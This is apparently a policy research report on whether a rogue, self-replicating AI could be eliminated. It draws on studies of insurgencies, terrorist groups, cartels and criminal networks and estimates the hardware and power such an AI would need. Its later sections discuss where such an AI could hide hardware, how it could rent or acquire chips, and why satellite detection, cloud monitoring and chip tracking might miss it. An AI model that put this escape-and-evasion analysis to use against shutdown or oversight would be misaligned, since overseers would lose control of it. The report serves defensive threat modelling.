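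Insurgents also have to replace their losses, whereas an AI can start a new instance without persuading or training anyone. But a government that kills a villager may drive his brothers to join the insurgents, so the effort to suppress a movement can supply it with recruits. Seizing a server doesn't help the AI in this way, and the AI has to find more hardware in a market that may be getting harder to buy from.

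Governments that fight insurgents also hold back, because harsher methods would kill civilians, break the law or lose them support. They would have less reason to hold back against an AI. An official can switch off a suspicious server without killing anyone, and can switch it on again if the suspicion was wrong. But borders would protect an AI at least as well as they protect insurgents, because it could rent machines in several countries without sending anyone across a border. Wijk's evidence that vast resources have failed to eliminate insurgents is therefore a weaker guide to AI than it seems. Borders may explain some of those failures, but others may be due to restraint that would not protect an AI.

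Hacker networks seem a closer match to a rogue AI because they also depend on computers, but when the police seize a hacker's servers, the hacker can usually rent new ones and start again. Seizing the servers that run a rogue AI removes the AI itself, unless there is another copy elsewhere.

Insurgents and hackers may not be the best comparison. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complains that fears about self-replicating AI rarely rest on analysis of similar autonomous systems, what constrained them, or the economics. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are an obvious candidate. Some have lingered on neglected computers for years after security companies learned how to remove them, which suggests that self-copying software can be very hard to eliminate. But a worm is tiny and can run on ordinary computers that nobody is looking after. Where an AI can hide depends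 on its minimum operating unit, the smallest set of connected hardware that can run one model at a useful speed. If that is a single gaming computer, an AI could hide in a great many homes and offices. If it is a rack of data-centre machines, there are far fewer places to hide, and the owners are more likely to notice that somebody is using their machines.

Finally, Wijk's premise about insurgents is open to question. The insurgencies that come to mind are mostly the ones that lasted long enough to become famous. Groups that the police broke up after six months are seldom written about, but a fair estimate of how hard insurgents are to eliminate has to count them too.

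## How insurgencies and criminal networks survive and end

A fair count of how armed groups end has to include the little-known ones. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) looked at 648 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006, recorded which had ended, and judged why. Most were far smaller than an insurgent movement, and some only wanted a government to change a single policy. But the list also includes insurgents who used terrorism, so it ranges from groups that a few arrests could end to groups that could fight an army.

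### What became of 648 groups

Jones and Libicki counted a group as ended at the earliest sign that it no longer existed or had given up terrorism. They attributed the ending to politics if the group had turned to peaceful methods, with or without a formal settlement. They attributed it to policing if police had captured or killed key members, to military force if soldiers had done so, and to victory if the group's objectives had been met. They classed a group as splintered if it broke up but its members went on using terrorism in other groups.

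| State of the group by 2006 | Groups | Share of all 648 |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 244 | 38% |
| Splintered | 136 | 21% |
| Ended through politics | 114 | 18% |
| Ended by policing | 107 | 17% |
| Ended in victory | 27 | 4% |
| Ended by military force | 20 | 3% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The book's best-known result is that 43% of groups ended through politics and 40% through policing. Those are shares of the 268 groups in the last four rows, whose terrorism ended when they did. A measure of how hard the groups were to stop must also include the other 380. Of all 648 groups, the authorities had forced about one in five to end, and almost three in five were still active or had members who had carried on elsewhere.

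These proportions are only a rough guide to survival. A group founded in 2005 counts as a survivor just as one founded in 1970 does, even though it had little time to fail. The incident database behind the list relies on media reports, and until 1998 it covered only international attacks. A cell that police broke up before its first bombing would probably not appear, so the true share of groups ended by police is likely higher.

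Groups that stopped fighting through a political settlement didn't necessarily disappear either. The Mozambican rebel movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in the national assembly two years later. In Colombia, the M-19 guerrillas negotiated a settlement in 1989 and helped write a new constitution. In both cases, the government ended the group's violence without eliminating the group.

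Only 27 of the 648 groups (4%) achieved their goals, and most of those goals were narrow, such as a change of policy or control of some territory. Jones and Libicki add that terrorism usually had little to do with the result. Several Armenian groups, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, events they had done nothing to bring about. No group that sought a social revolution, or an empire spanning several countries, achieved it. The African National Congress, whose leader became president of South Africa, is one of the few clear successes. The share of groups that took national power must therefore be well below 4%.

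### The few that grow large

A group that becomes strong enough to wage an insurgency has much better prospects. Jones and Libicki count a conflict as an insurgency if a group is trying to overthrow the government or secede, more than 1,000 people have died, and each side has lost more than 100. Of the groups that reached this stage and then ended, nearly half negotiated a settlement and a quarter won. Armies defeated 19% according to the book's summary, or 25% according to a later chapter.

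Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, but the overall victory rate was only 4% because few groups grew that large. Nearly two-thirds of the 648 had fewer than 100 members, and only 30 ever had more than 10,000. Groups of under 1,000 hardly ever won, and policing was quite effective against them, but it almost never ended a larger group. People who cite insurgencies as proof that armed groups are hard to destroy are therefore mostly citing groups that had already grown too large for policing to work well.

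A group's size may be partly a result of its survival. Jones and Libicki found that a group's peak size explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, and that adding ideology, national income, type of government and breadth of goals raised this only to 34%. But they point out that a group that lasts twenty years has had twenty years to recruit. Presumably people are also more willing to join a movement that looks likely to win.

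Two other RAND studies deal only with insurgencies. In *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki (2010) sorted 89 insurgencies into government victories, government losses, mixed outcomes such as stalemates or negotiated settlements, and conflicts that were inconclusive or ongoing. They found that modern insurgencies last about ten years, that governments win more often than they lose, and that an insurgency is crippled when a state sponsor withdraws its support.

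*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) compared 71 insurgencies that had begun and ended since the Second World War, and classed each as a win for the insurgents or the government's side. This design suits a study of what winning governments do differently, but it is less suitable for measuring how often insurgents survive. It excludes rebellions that were still going on, and a peace deal that gave the rebels a share of power would have to count as a win for one side. Connable and Libicki's categories fit this report's comparison better because they leave room for a movement that neither wins nor goes away.

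### Informers, neighbours and foreign sponsors

Jones and Libicki attribute the record of the police mainly to local knowledge. Officers based permanently in a town understand it better than soldiers passing through and have better sources among its residents. In Quebec, police surveillance and informants led to a run of arrests and convictions between 1970 and 1972 that coincided with the end of separatist violence. The Black Liberation Army, which ambushed American police officers about 20 times, had 18 members in prison by 1974 and did little afterwards. The United Freedom Front claimed roughly ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, and the police had arrested all seven of its known members by the end of 1985.

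A group that small can't lose many members to arrest, and each prisoner knows things about the others. In the 1980s, the Italian government's policy of "repentance" offered terrorists shorter sentences for information that helped to dismantle their organisations, and 389 had accepted by 1989. Some people leave without such an offer because they find life underground unbearable. Hans-Joachim Klein, a West German who took part in seizing the oil ministers of OPEC countries in Vienna in 1975, wrote that he was tired of being constantly on the run and of his comrades' callousness about human life.

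Soldiers have a harder time with groups of this size because there is so little to attack. If an army occupies a group's area, the group can move. Jones and Libicki could find no effect on al-Qaeda from the cruise missiles that the United States fired at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, after the bombing of two of its embassies. Heavy force may also kill civilians and turn their neighbours against the government, which deprives it of informants and gives the group recruits. Armies did better against larger forces that had to stand and fight. Britain sent about 4,500 soldiers and an aircraft carrier to Sierra Leone in 2000, and they were pivotal in routing the Revolutionary United Front rebels.

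Sanctuary and sponsorship help a group survive this pressure. Years after the American invasion of Afghanistan, al-Qaeda's leaders were still issuing strategy from a hub in Pakistan, and by 2008 Jones and Libicki judged it a strong and competent organisation. Relying on a sponsor is also a weakness, because the sponsor can lose interest or cease to exist. The left-wing guerrillas of the FMLN in El Salvador lost their outside assistance as the Soviet Union collapsed, and they made peace with the government in January 1992. That case fits Connable and Libicki's finding about state support. The causes also overlap in it, because the FMLN ended through politics but losing its sponsor gave it a reason to negotiate.

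Settlement depends on what a group wants. A government can give up a policy or a province more easily than it can agree to overturn the whole social order, and it has nothing to offer a group that wants to replace several governments at once. This may partly explain why religious groups last so long. Only 32% of them had ended by 2006, compared with 62% of all groups. Religious groups were also younger on average, but Jones and Libicki still found that they were more likely to survive than other groups that started in the same period. None of the 45 religious groups that ended had won. Of these, 26 splintered, 13 were defeated by policing and three by military force, and only three went into politics.

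### Losing a leader

Governments often try to end or weaken a group by killing or capturing its leaders, a tactic called decapitation. Jones and Libicki can't say how well this works because they counted it as policing or military force, depending on who did it. Three political scientists who studied it directly came to different conclusions.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that losing a leader did not make groups more likely to collapse, and that large, old and religious groups were especially resilient. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) found that removing insurgent leaders made governments more likely to win and reduced violence. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that terrorist groups that lost a leader ended sooner than those that did not, and that the effect was greatest when the group was young.

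Much of the disagreement over whether removing leaders helps end a group comes from which groups researchers compared. Jordan compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not. But governments put most effort into hunting the leaders of dangerous, well-established groups, which would probably have outlasted the others anyway. That could make removing leaders look useless even if it did some good.

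Johnston tried to avoid this problem by comparing governments' successful attempts to remove a leader with their failed ones. Whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck, so the two sets of groups should be similar in other ways. His study is therefore the most convincing evidence that decapitation has an effect. However, he measured outcomes such as who won the war and how many attacks there were, and a government can win a war without eliminating the enemy.

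Price followed groups over their whole lives and examined how losing a leader changed their risk of ending at any later time, while Jordan examined whether they became inactive soon afterwards. Both can be right about the same groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, and that losing its leader raises this to 8%. After two years, about 85% of the groups that lost a leader would still exist, compared with 90% of the others, so decapitation would seem to have failed. After ten years, the figures would be 43% and 60%. Decapitation can therefore shorten the lives of many groups even if few of them collapse quickly.

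Price also expects leaders to matter more in terrorist groups than in most organisations, because such groups work in secret and depend on shared beliefs. A leader may not have written down how things are done, and a successor may not command the same loyalty. If that is right, decapitation most threatens young groups that rely on one person, while an older movement with deputies and routines can replace a leader who dies.

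### Networks that grow back

Criminal networks may depend on their leaders even less. Public Safety Canada's research digest *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) describes work by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) on illegal cannabis growing in the Netherlands. They mapped who worked with whom by combining police intelligence from 2008 to 2012, much of it from informants, with arrest records from the same region. They then identified what each person did in the business. Some roles were common and easy to fill, while others were harder to replace, such as coordinators, owners of shops that sold growing equipment, and specialists who tampered with the electricity supply.

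Duijn and his colleagues used a computer model to test five ways of breaking up a criminal network. Two removed the best-connected people, two removed people with valuable skills or roles, and one removed people at random. After each removal, the simulated network repaired itself according to one of three sets of rules. None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. They suggest that the original network had been inefficient because nothing had forced it to improve, and that losing members made it reorganise.

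Their advice to the police is more hopeful than this result. They found that intervening works better against a recently formed network than against an old one, which matches Price's finding about young terrorist groups. They also argue that a more efficient network becomes more visible over time, because replacements have to make new contacts, which the police can observe. Years of steady pressure could therefore expose weaknesses in a network, even though a single wave of arrests may accomplish little.

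Arresting central people works better in other simulations. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compares the random removal of members with five targeted strategies. The network broke up fastest when the simulation removed people with high betweenness, meaning those who most often lie on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. A broker who introduces smugglers to buyers would score highly. Similarly, in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, which uses data on a real street gang, removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage. But when the simulation let the gang recover, the network became more compact than before. As with decapitation, the measured effect depends partly on how soon after the removals it is measured.

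van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, followed the recovery more closely. They had Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, which showed that people in criminal organisations tended to link up with others whose roles differed from their own and kept their connections sparse. In their model, each person repeatedly decides whether to take part in crime and whom to work with, weighing the likely gains against the risks. The researchers adjusted the model until it produced networks like the real ones, then simulated arrests, social programmes and the recruitment of informants.

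Many of the simulated networks returned to their previous level of crime. Arresting people with high betweenness, who connect otherwise distant members, was among the most effective measures, but its effects wore off. Some interventions left a network with fewer connections but more criminal activity, which the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification". The remaining members had split into smaller groups that were harder to watch. In *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a University of Amsterdam press release about the published study, the researchers recommend monitoring how a network changes after each intervention instead of relying on one big operation.

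All these studies simulate recovery on a computer, using rules that the researchers chose. If the rules let members find replacements easily, the simulated network will recover easily. There are reasons to think that real criminals can often find replacements easily too. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, notes that replacements tend to be close at hand because criminal ties so often grow out of family and other existing relationships. A relative who already knows the business also needs little vetting.

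Direct evidence of recovery is harder to interpret. Van Elteren and colleagues cite Operation Venetic, in which French, British and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months, Dutch authorities were again making huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon reached record levels. The drug trade survived, but the same networks may not have, because competitors could have taken over the customers of those arrested. A trade with willing buyers can outlive every organisation that supplies it, so its survival is weak evidence about how hard any one organisation is to destroy.

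Networks can also avoid detection by staying small. Public Safety Canada summarises research on the black market for cigarettes in Germany in the 1990s, with a focus on Berlin. Customs investigators had registered only one suspect in 91.6% of cases, and the largest case had 17. Investigators may have missed the people behind many of the sellers, but the pattern fits a familiar trade-off in which a bigger operation makes more money and is more likely to be discovered. The more elaborate businesses hid among legal ones, often by setting up front companies.

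Technical secrecy helps only until someone makes a mistake. The online drug market Silk Road used the anonymity software Tor to hide its server's location and took payment only in Bitcoin. According to the same digest, investigators could not break the encryption, so they caught the owner by exploiting his carelessness and doing ordinary police work.

### Recruiting faster than the police can arrest

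Mexican drug cartels have grown despite losing members at a rate that would destroy most organisations. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) studied how in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*. Nobody has a membership list, so they inferred the cartels' size from data on murders, missing people, imprisonments, and alliances and rivalries among 150 cartels. They estimated that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, which would make them the country's fifth-largest employer.

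In 2021, by their estimate, the cartels recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in fighting with one another and 5,700 to arrest, and ended the year about 7,000 members larger. About 285,000 people belonged to a cartel at some point in the ten years, and by the end 18% of them were dead and 20% were in prison. Joining a cartel evidently turns out badly for many members, but the cartels have not run short of recruits.

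The model behind these figures treats recruitment as proportional to membership, since more members can bring in more recruits. It assumes that the police can arrest only a fixed number of people a week, whatever the cartels' size. For a single cartel with no rivals, it comes down to

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \rho C - \eta - \omega C^2$$

Here *C* is the number of members, *ρ* is the rate at which each member brings in recruits, and *η* is the number of arrests per week. The last term stands for desertions and internal quarrels, which grow quickly as the cartel gets larger. The cartel can hold its numbers steady only if

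$$\eta \leq \frac{\rho^2}{4\omega}$$

The number of arrests the cartel can withstand therefore rises with the square of its recruitment rate. If recruitment goes up by 10%, the police have to make 21% more arrests to destroy it.

Because the number of arrests is fixed, a larger membership also lowers each member's risk of arrest. At about 110 arrests a week, a member's chance of being arrested in a year is 5% if the cartels have 115,000 members and just over 3% if they have 175,000. The fixed number of arrests is an assumption about the police, though, and a government could raise it by hiring more officers as the cartels grew.

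Prieto-Curiel and colleagues used the model to compare two policies. With twice as many arrests, the cartels would still have 6% more members by 2027 and kill 8% more people. Halving recruitment would reduce membership by 11% and deaths by 25%. Even if recruitment stopped entirely, violence would take three years to return to its 2012 level.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast. Doubling arrests would remove another 5,700 people a year, but the cartels were growing by 7,000. Halving recruitment would keep out about 9,650 a year. It does better partly because it is a bigger change, and nobody knows what either policy would cost. By the same arithmetic, tripling arrests would also make the cartels shrink, so the figures don't support the title's claim that cutting recruitment is "the only way".

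The paper also claims that the cartels must recruit at least 350 people a week to avoid collapse. But by its own estimates for 2021, about 235 a week would have replaced everyone they lost, and 350 is closer to the number they actually recruit.

Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, a reply to the paper, makes the more basic objection that the estimate of the cartels' size depends on assumptions about how many of the country's dead, missing and imprisoned belonged to a cartel. Prieto-Curiel and his colleagues assumed that 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of prisoners did. They tried somewhat higher and lower totals and got between 160,000 and 185,000 members, but the data can't show that the true shares lie within the range they tried.

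Rojas's objection weakens the estimate of cartel membership more than the explanation that recruitment sustains the cartels. Whatever the exact numbers, the cartels have gone through many years of killings and arrests without running out of people, and only recruitment can account for that. But the estimates cover 150 cartels combined. A particular cartel may collapse or break up while the total keeps rising, and the model predicts that large cartels will split into smaller ones. The cartels' numbers also don't mean that they are close to governing Mexico. They are businesses, and they already have roughly what they want from the state, because they have corrupted officials and taken over parts of several legal trades.

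### Which of these factors an AI would share

Like human groups, a rogue AI would need income and secrecy and could benefit from a sanctuary or a sponsor. It would need hardware and copies of its weights instead of recruits, so its opponents would have to restrict the supply of machines rather than the supply of angry or unemployed young men. Paid accomplices and willing hosts could only partly replace local support, and they could also turn informer. Police would have to find and switch off instances as well as arrest the people who help them. Decapitation might have no counterpart if any instance could do the work of any other, though an AI that relied on one instance to coordinate the rest would have the same weakness as a young terrorist group. The AI could also split if its copies developed different goals. Some terrorist groups turned to politics through a negotiated settlement. A settlement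 with an AI would require it and a government to trust each other's promises, and human history is no guide to how often that would happen.

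## How much hardware a human-level AI needs, and how visible it is

An insurgent movement reduced to one member can still survive in a spare room, on about 100 watts of power from food that any shop sells. A rogue AI can't shrink that far, because it needs enough chips to hold the whole model. People who think this dependence on compute would cripple a rogue AI tend to assume it needs many chips that are easy to watch, while people who expect it to survive tend to assume a few common chips are enough.

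### Why a model has to fit in memory

A language model writes text one token at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain in an engineering article for the cloud company DigitalOcean that the chips must read the model's weights from the fast memory attached to them for every new token, so the speed of that memory limits how quickly the model can write. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that researchers still use as a unit for comparing others, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory and can read about 3,350 GB from it per second.

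Ordinary storage is far slower. A good solid-state drive might deliver 10 GB a second. A model of 10 terabytes (TB), or 10,000 GB, that uses only a quarter of its weights for any one token would have to read 2,500 GB from the drive per token. That would take over four minutes, and writing 1,000 words would take almost four days.

A model too large for one chip is usually split across several, each holding part of the weights (Seferis and Fist, 2026, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). The chips then have to pass intermediate results to one another. The smallest group of chips that can run the model therefore needs enough memory to hold all the weights, with some to spare, and connections fast enough to carry this traffic.

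A model spread over several servers is vulnerable to the loss of any one of them. If one of twenty servers fails, a twentieth of the model's weights are missing and every instance stops until a replacement is running, whereas a guerrilla band of twenty that loses one member still has nineteen. If each server is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty are running only 82% of the time. Spare servers would solve most of this problem but would add to the hardware needed.

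### A ten-terabyte model

In 2024, participants in the debate over ARA roughly estimated the hardware a very large model would need. They assumed 10 trillion one-byte weights (10 TB) and a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights (here a quarter) to produce each token. They spread the model over twenty servers with eight H100s each. Those servers have 12.8 TB of fast memory in total, enough to hold the weights with 2.8 TB left over.

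The servers work like an assembly line. Each holds one slice of the model and hands its result to the next. For each token, the result is a list of 32,768 numbers, or about 32 kilobytes. If the link between servers carries 1 GB a second, the most it can handle is

$$\frac{10^9\ \text{bytes per second}}{32{,}768\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 30{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}$$

Links seldom run at full capacity, so the estimate halves this to 15,000. Using a weight takes about two arithmetical operations, which means that each server does

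$$\frac{2 \times 10^{13}}{4 \times 20} = 2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{operations per token}$$

At 15,000 tokens a second, the chips run at 20–25% of their top speed. By this estimate, a 1 GB-a-second link is borderline but probably fast enough, though the link could be a much tighter limit for a model that uses a smaller fraction of its weights at a time.

The 15,000 tokens are the total for all instances, and each instance would be slow. Eight H100s need about 19 milliseconds to read their 500 GB slice of the model, so reading all twenty slices in turn takes 0.37 seconds. Each instance would therefore write about 2.7 tokens, or two words, a second, which is a little slower than people talk. If the servers were so far apart that each handover took 20 milliseconds, the speed would drop by half.

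Each instance also needs memory for a record of the text it is working on. Suppose that takes 10 GB. The remaining 2.8 TB would hold 280 instances, which would write only about 750 tokens a second in total. But an AI that works on long tasks reads much more than it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models such work as requests with 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. At those ratios, the 280 instances would have to send about 20,000 or almost 100,000 tokens a second over a link that can carry 30,000. Software can avoid much of this traffic by saving its results for text it has already read, so "borderline" seems about right.

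Newer hardware relaxes some of these limits. Epoch AI's analysis assumes racks that each connect 72 of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips. A GB200 rack has about 13 TB of fast memory, so the 10 TB model would fit in one rack and run much faster than on the twenty servers. The size of the model is the weakest assumption. It was a guess made in 2024 about a future system, and the leading laboratories keep the sizes of their models secret.

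### A trillion-parameter model

Developers of open-weight models do publish sizes. The Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI have about 1 trillion parameters, or weights, and Epoch AI described one of them, Kimi K2.6, as the most capable open model at the time of its analysis. At one byte each, the weights take about 1 TB, a tenth of the 2024 guess. Two eight-chip H100 servers would hold them and leave 280 GB of memory free, enough for 28 instances at 10 GB each. The two servers, working in turn, could give each instance about 27 tokens a second. Storing each weight in half a byte would let the model fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality.

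An H100 chip is rated at about 0.7 kilowatts (kW), but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice the combined rating of its chips. One very large site, by Epoch AI's figures, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. That comes to 1.6 kW and $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and cooling.

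| | 10 TB model | 1 TB model | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips needed | 160 | 16 | – |
| Capital cost | $8 million | $800,000 | – |
| Power for the whole unit | 250 kW | 25 kW | 0.1 kW |
| Instances it can run at once | 280 | 28 | – |
| Power per instance | 0.9 kW | 0.9 kW | 0.1 kW |
| Tokens per second, each | 2.7 | 27 | about 3, speaking |

These figures are accurate to within a factor of a few at best. The number of instances depends directly on the assumed 10 GB, and an instance may need many more tokens than a person needs words to do the same job.

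Even so, one AI worker looks cheap. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs less than $1,000 a year. It uses about nine times as much power as a human body, but it can work around the clock. A person who burns 100 watts all year and works 2,000 hours uses about 440 watt-hours for each hour worked, roughly half what the AI uses.

A rogue AI can't run one worker on one worker's share of the hardware. A single instance of the larger model needs all 160 chips, just as 280 instances do. The average number of chips per copy therefore understates what an escaped copy would need. If a developer ran a million copies on 3 million chips, the average would be three chips per copy, but three H100s hold only 240 GB, which is too little for either model in the table.

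An AI that split into the separate cells Wijk has in mind would need at least one unit per cell, so the size of the unit also limits how many cells it could have. An AI running 1,600 instances of the smaller model would need nearly 60 units anyway, so splitting into 100 cells would less than double its hardware. The same number of instances of the larger model would fit in six units. Splitting those into 100 cells would require 16,000 chips and 25 megawatts, and most of that capacity would be unused.

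It is uncertain which column applies to a human-level AI, but the open-weight models of 2026 are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they had trailed by about four months since January on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Developers can tune models to do well on tests, so open-weight models may lag further behind in practical work. But if the lag is anything like four months, then soon after a developer built a human-level model that only it could run, anyone with a couple of servers could run one nearly as capable. A rogue AI might then fit on 16 chips, though it could equally be a closed model that needs ten times as many.

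### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, counting each chip by how many operations per second it can perform relative to an H100. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the total, so the total was about 20 million. Epoch AI calculated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining share, nearly a quarter, belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI, and many smaller owners.

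This concentration supports the view that compute is easy to police. If five companies checked what ran on their machines, they would cover most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, where one government has jurisdiction over it.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a model that went rogue on its developer's account would usually be running in a cloud company's data center, and either the developer or the cloud company could shut it down. According to Seferis and Fist, cloud companies already collect information on the hardware each customer requests and for how long, the traffic in and out, the energy used, and identity details such as billing addresses. But their proposal is meant to catch people who are secretly training a leading model, which fewer than ten companies in the world have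 the hardware to do. Running a model takes far less hardware, so a rogue AI on 16 chips would look like any other small customer in these records.

The remaining 29% is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and a rogue AI would need very few of them. One in every thousand chips worldwide, or 20,000, could run about 35,000 instances of either model in the table. One in every hundred could run about 350,000, twice the estimated 175,000 members of Mexico's cartels. These conversions are rough because an H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, not memory.

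Nobody knows exactly where all these chips are. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded the correction of an error that had inflated the number of chips held by "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents. Such estimates come from company accounts and analysts' reports, so they are of little use for finding someone who has only sixteen chips. They also cover only the leading data-centre chips, not the graphics cards in home computers. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory couldn't hold either model in the table, but it could hold one with about 40 billion parameters at half a byte each.

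### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is evidence of how well a government can keep chips from a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of all the AI compute in China.

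Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that were diverted from legal supply chains according to indictments and news reports, almost 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rest on guesses. The first assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

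Other evidence supports this. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

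A supply of 660,000 chips would run about a million instances of either model in the table. If controls let that many chips through, they won't stop every rogue AI from getting 16. But the smugglers were supplying China, where selling restricted chips is legal, so dealers could advertise there and their customers could install the hardware openly. A rogue AI without the backing of such a country would have to keep the machines hidden for as long as it used them.

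Large transactions also left plenty of evidence. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company that had no room for so many machines. Another order, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, though Epoch AI still counts its roughly 2,400 chips as smuggled. Epoch AI says smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. Discovering those deals afterwards is too late to keep the chips out of China, but it could still help a government hunting a rogue AI, since the sales records might lead to machines that are still running.

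### Proposals for tracking chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the recipient, and would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to help check the chips there against the declared inventory. Officials would also verify that old chips were scrapped, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

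Changes to the chips' built-in software would let them enforce some of the restrictions. A chip could estimate its position from how long signals take to reach it from several known places, and switch itself off if it had crossed a forbidden border. It could require fresh authorisation at regular intervals and stop working without it. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have terrorists and hostile states in mind, and some of these measures would do less against a rogue AI. Signal timing locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country but not the building. An AI that rents or breaks into a server is using an authorised chip that is where it should be. Regular authorisation would become useful once investigators knew which chips the AI was using, since they could disable them without a raid.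 Limits on connections between chips would matter most for a very large model, which needs many chips working together to run.

The paper also claims that satellite images make undeclared data centres easy to detect. This is plausible for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts and needs its own substation. But the 25 kW unit in the table uses about as much power as twenty American homes, less than a forty-thousandth of what the 1.1-gigawatt site uses. Even the 250 kW unit uses no more than a large supermarket. A satellite is unlikely to pick out either unit. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that chip-based measures would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not that they would be perfectly secure.

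### The rules in late 2026

American law is moving in this direction, though not as far. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

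The act would not require chips to have an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the measure, quotes a clause under which nothing in the act requires mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The final wording may differ, but under this version officials would learn that a chip had moved and would still have to recover it physically.

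Nvidia has begun to do some tracking itself. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company will require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's identity and location, and will inspect some sites in person. When Nvidia announced this, the software covered just over 100,000 chips, about 1% of the world's stock.

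On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department also issued restrictions on remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, to take effect after 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* explains that they are meant to stop Chinese firms from renting chips they can't buy. To comply, data centres will have to find out more about who their customers are, which could inconvenience a rogue AI too.

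All these measures are aimed at China, which leaves gaps in their coverage. The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States, but nearly three-quarters of the compute stays there. A rogue AI on a server in Ohio would be using hardware the act doesn't cover. If the authorities came to fear rogue AI as much as they fear Chinese competition, they would have a working system that they could extend to domestic chips.

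### Which way the trends point

Two trends are making it easier for an AI of a given ability to find enough hardware to run on. First, the world's stock of AI computing power is growing much faster than the largest companies' share of it. The share outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the amount roughly quadrupled if the total stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for a recent year. Second, newer chips are better suited to running models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

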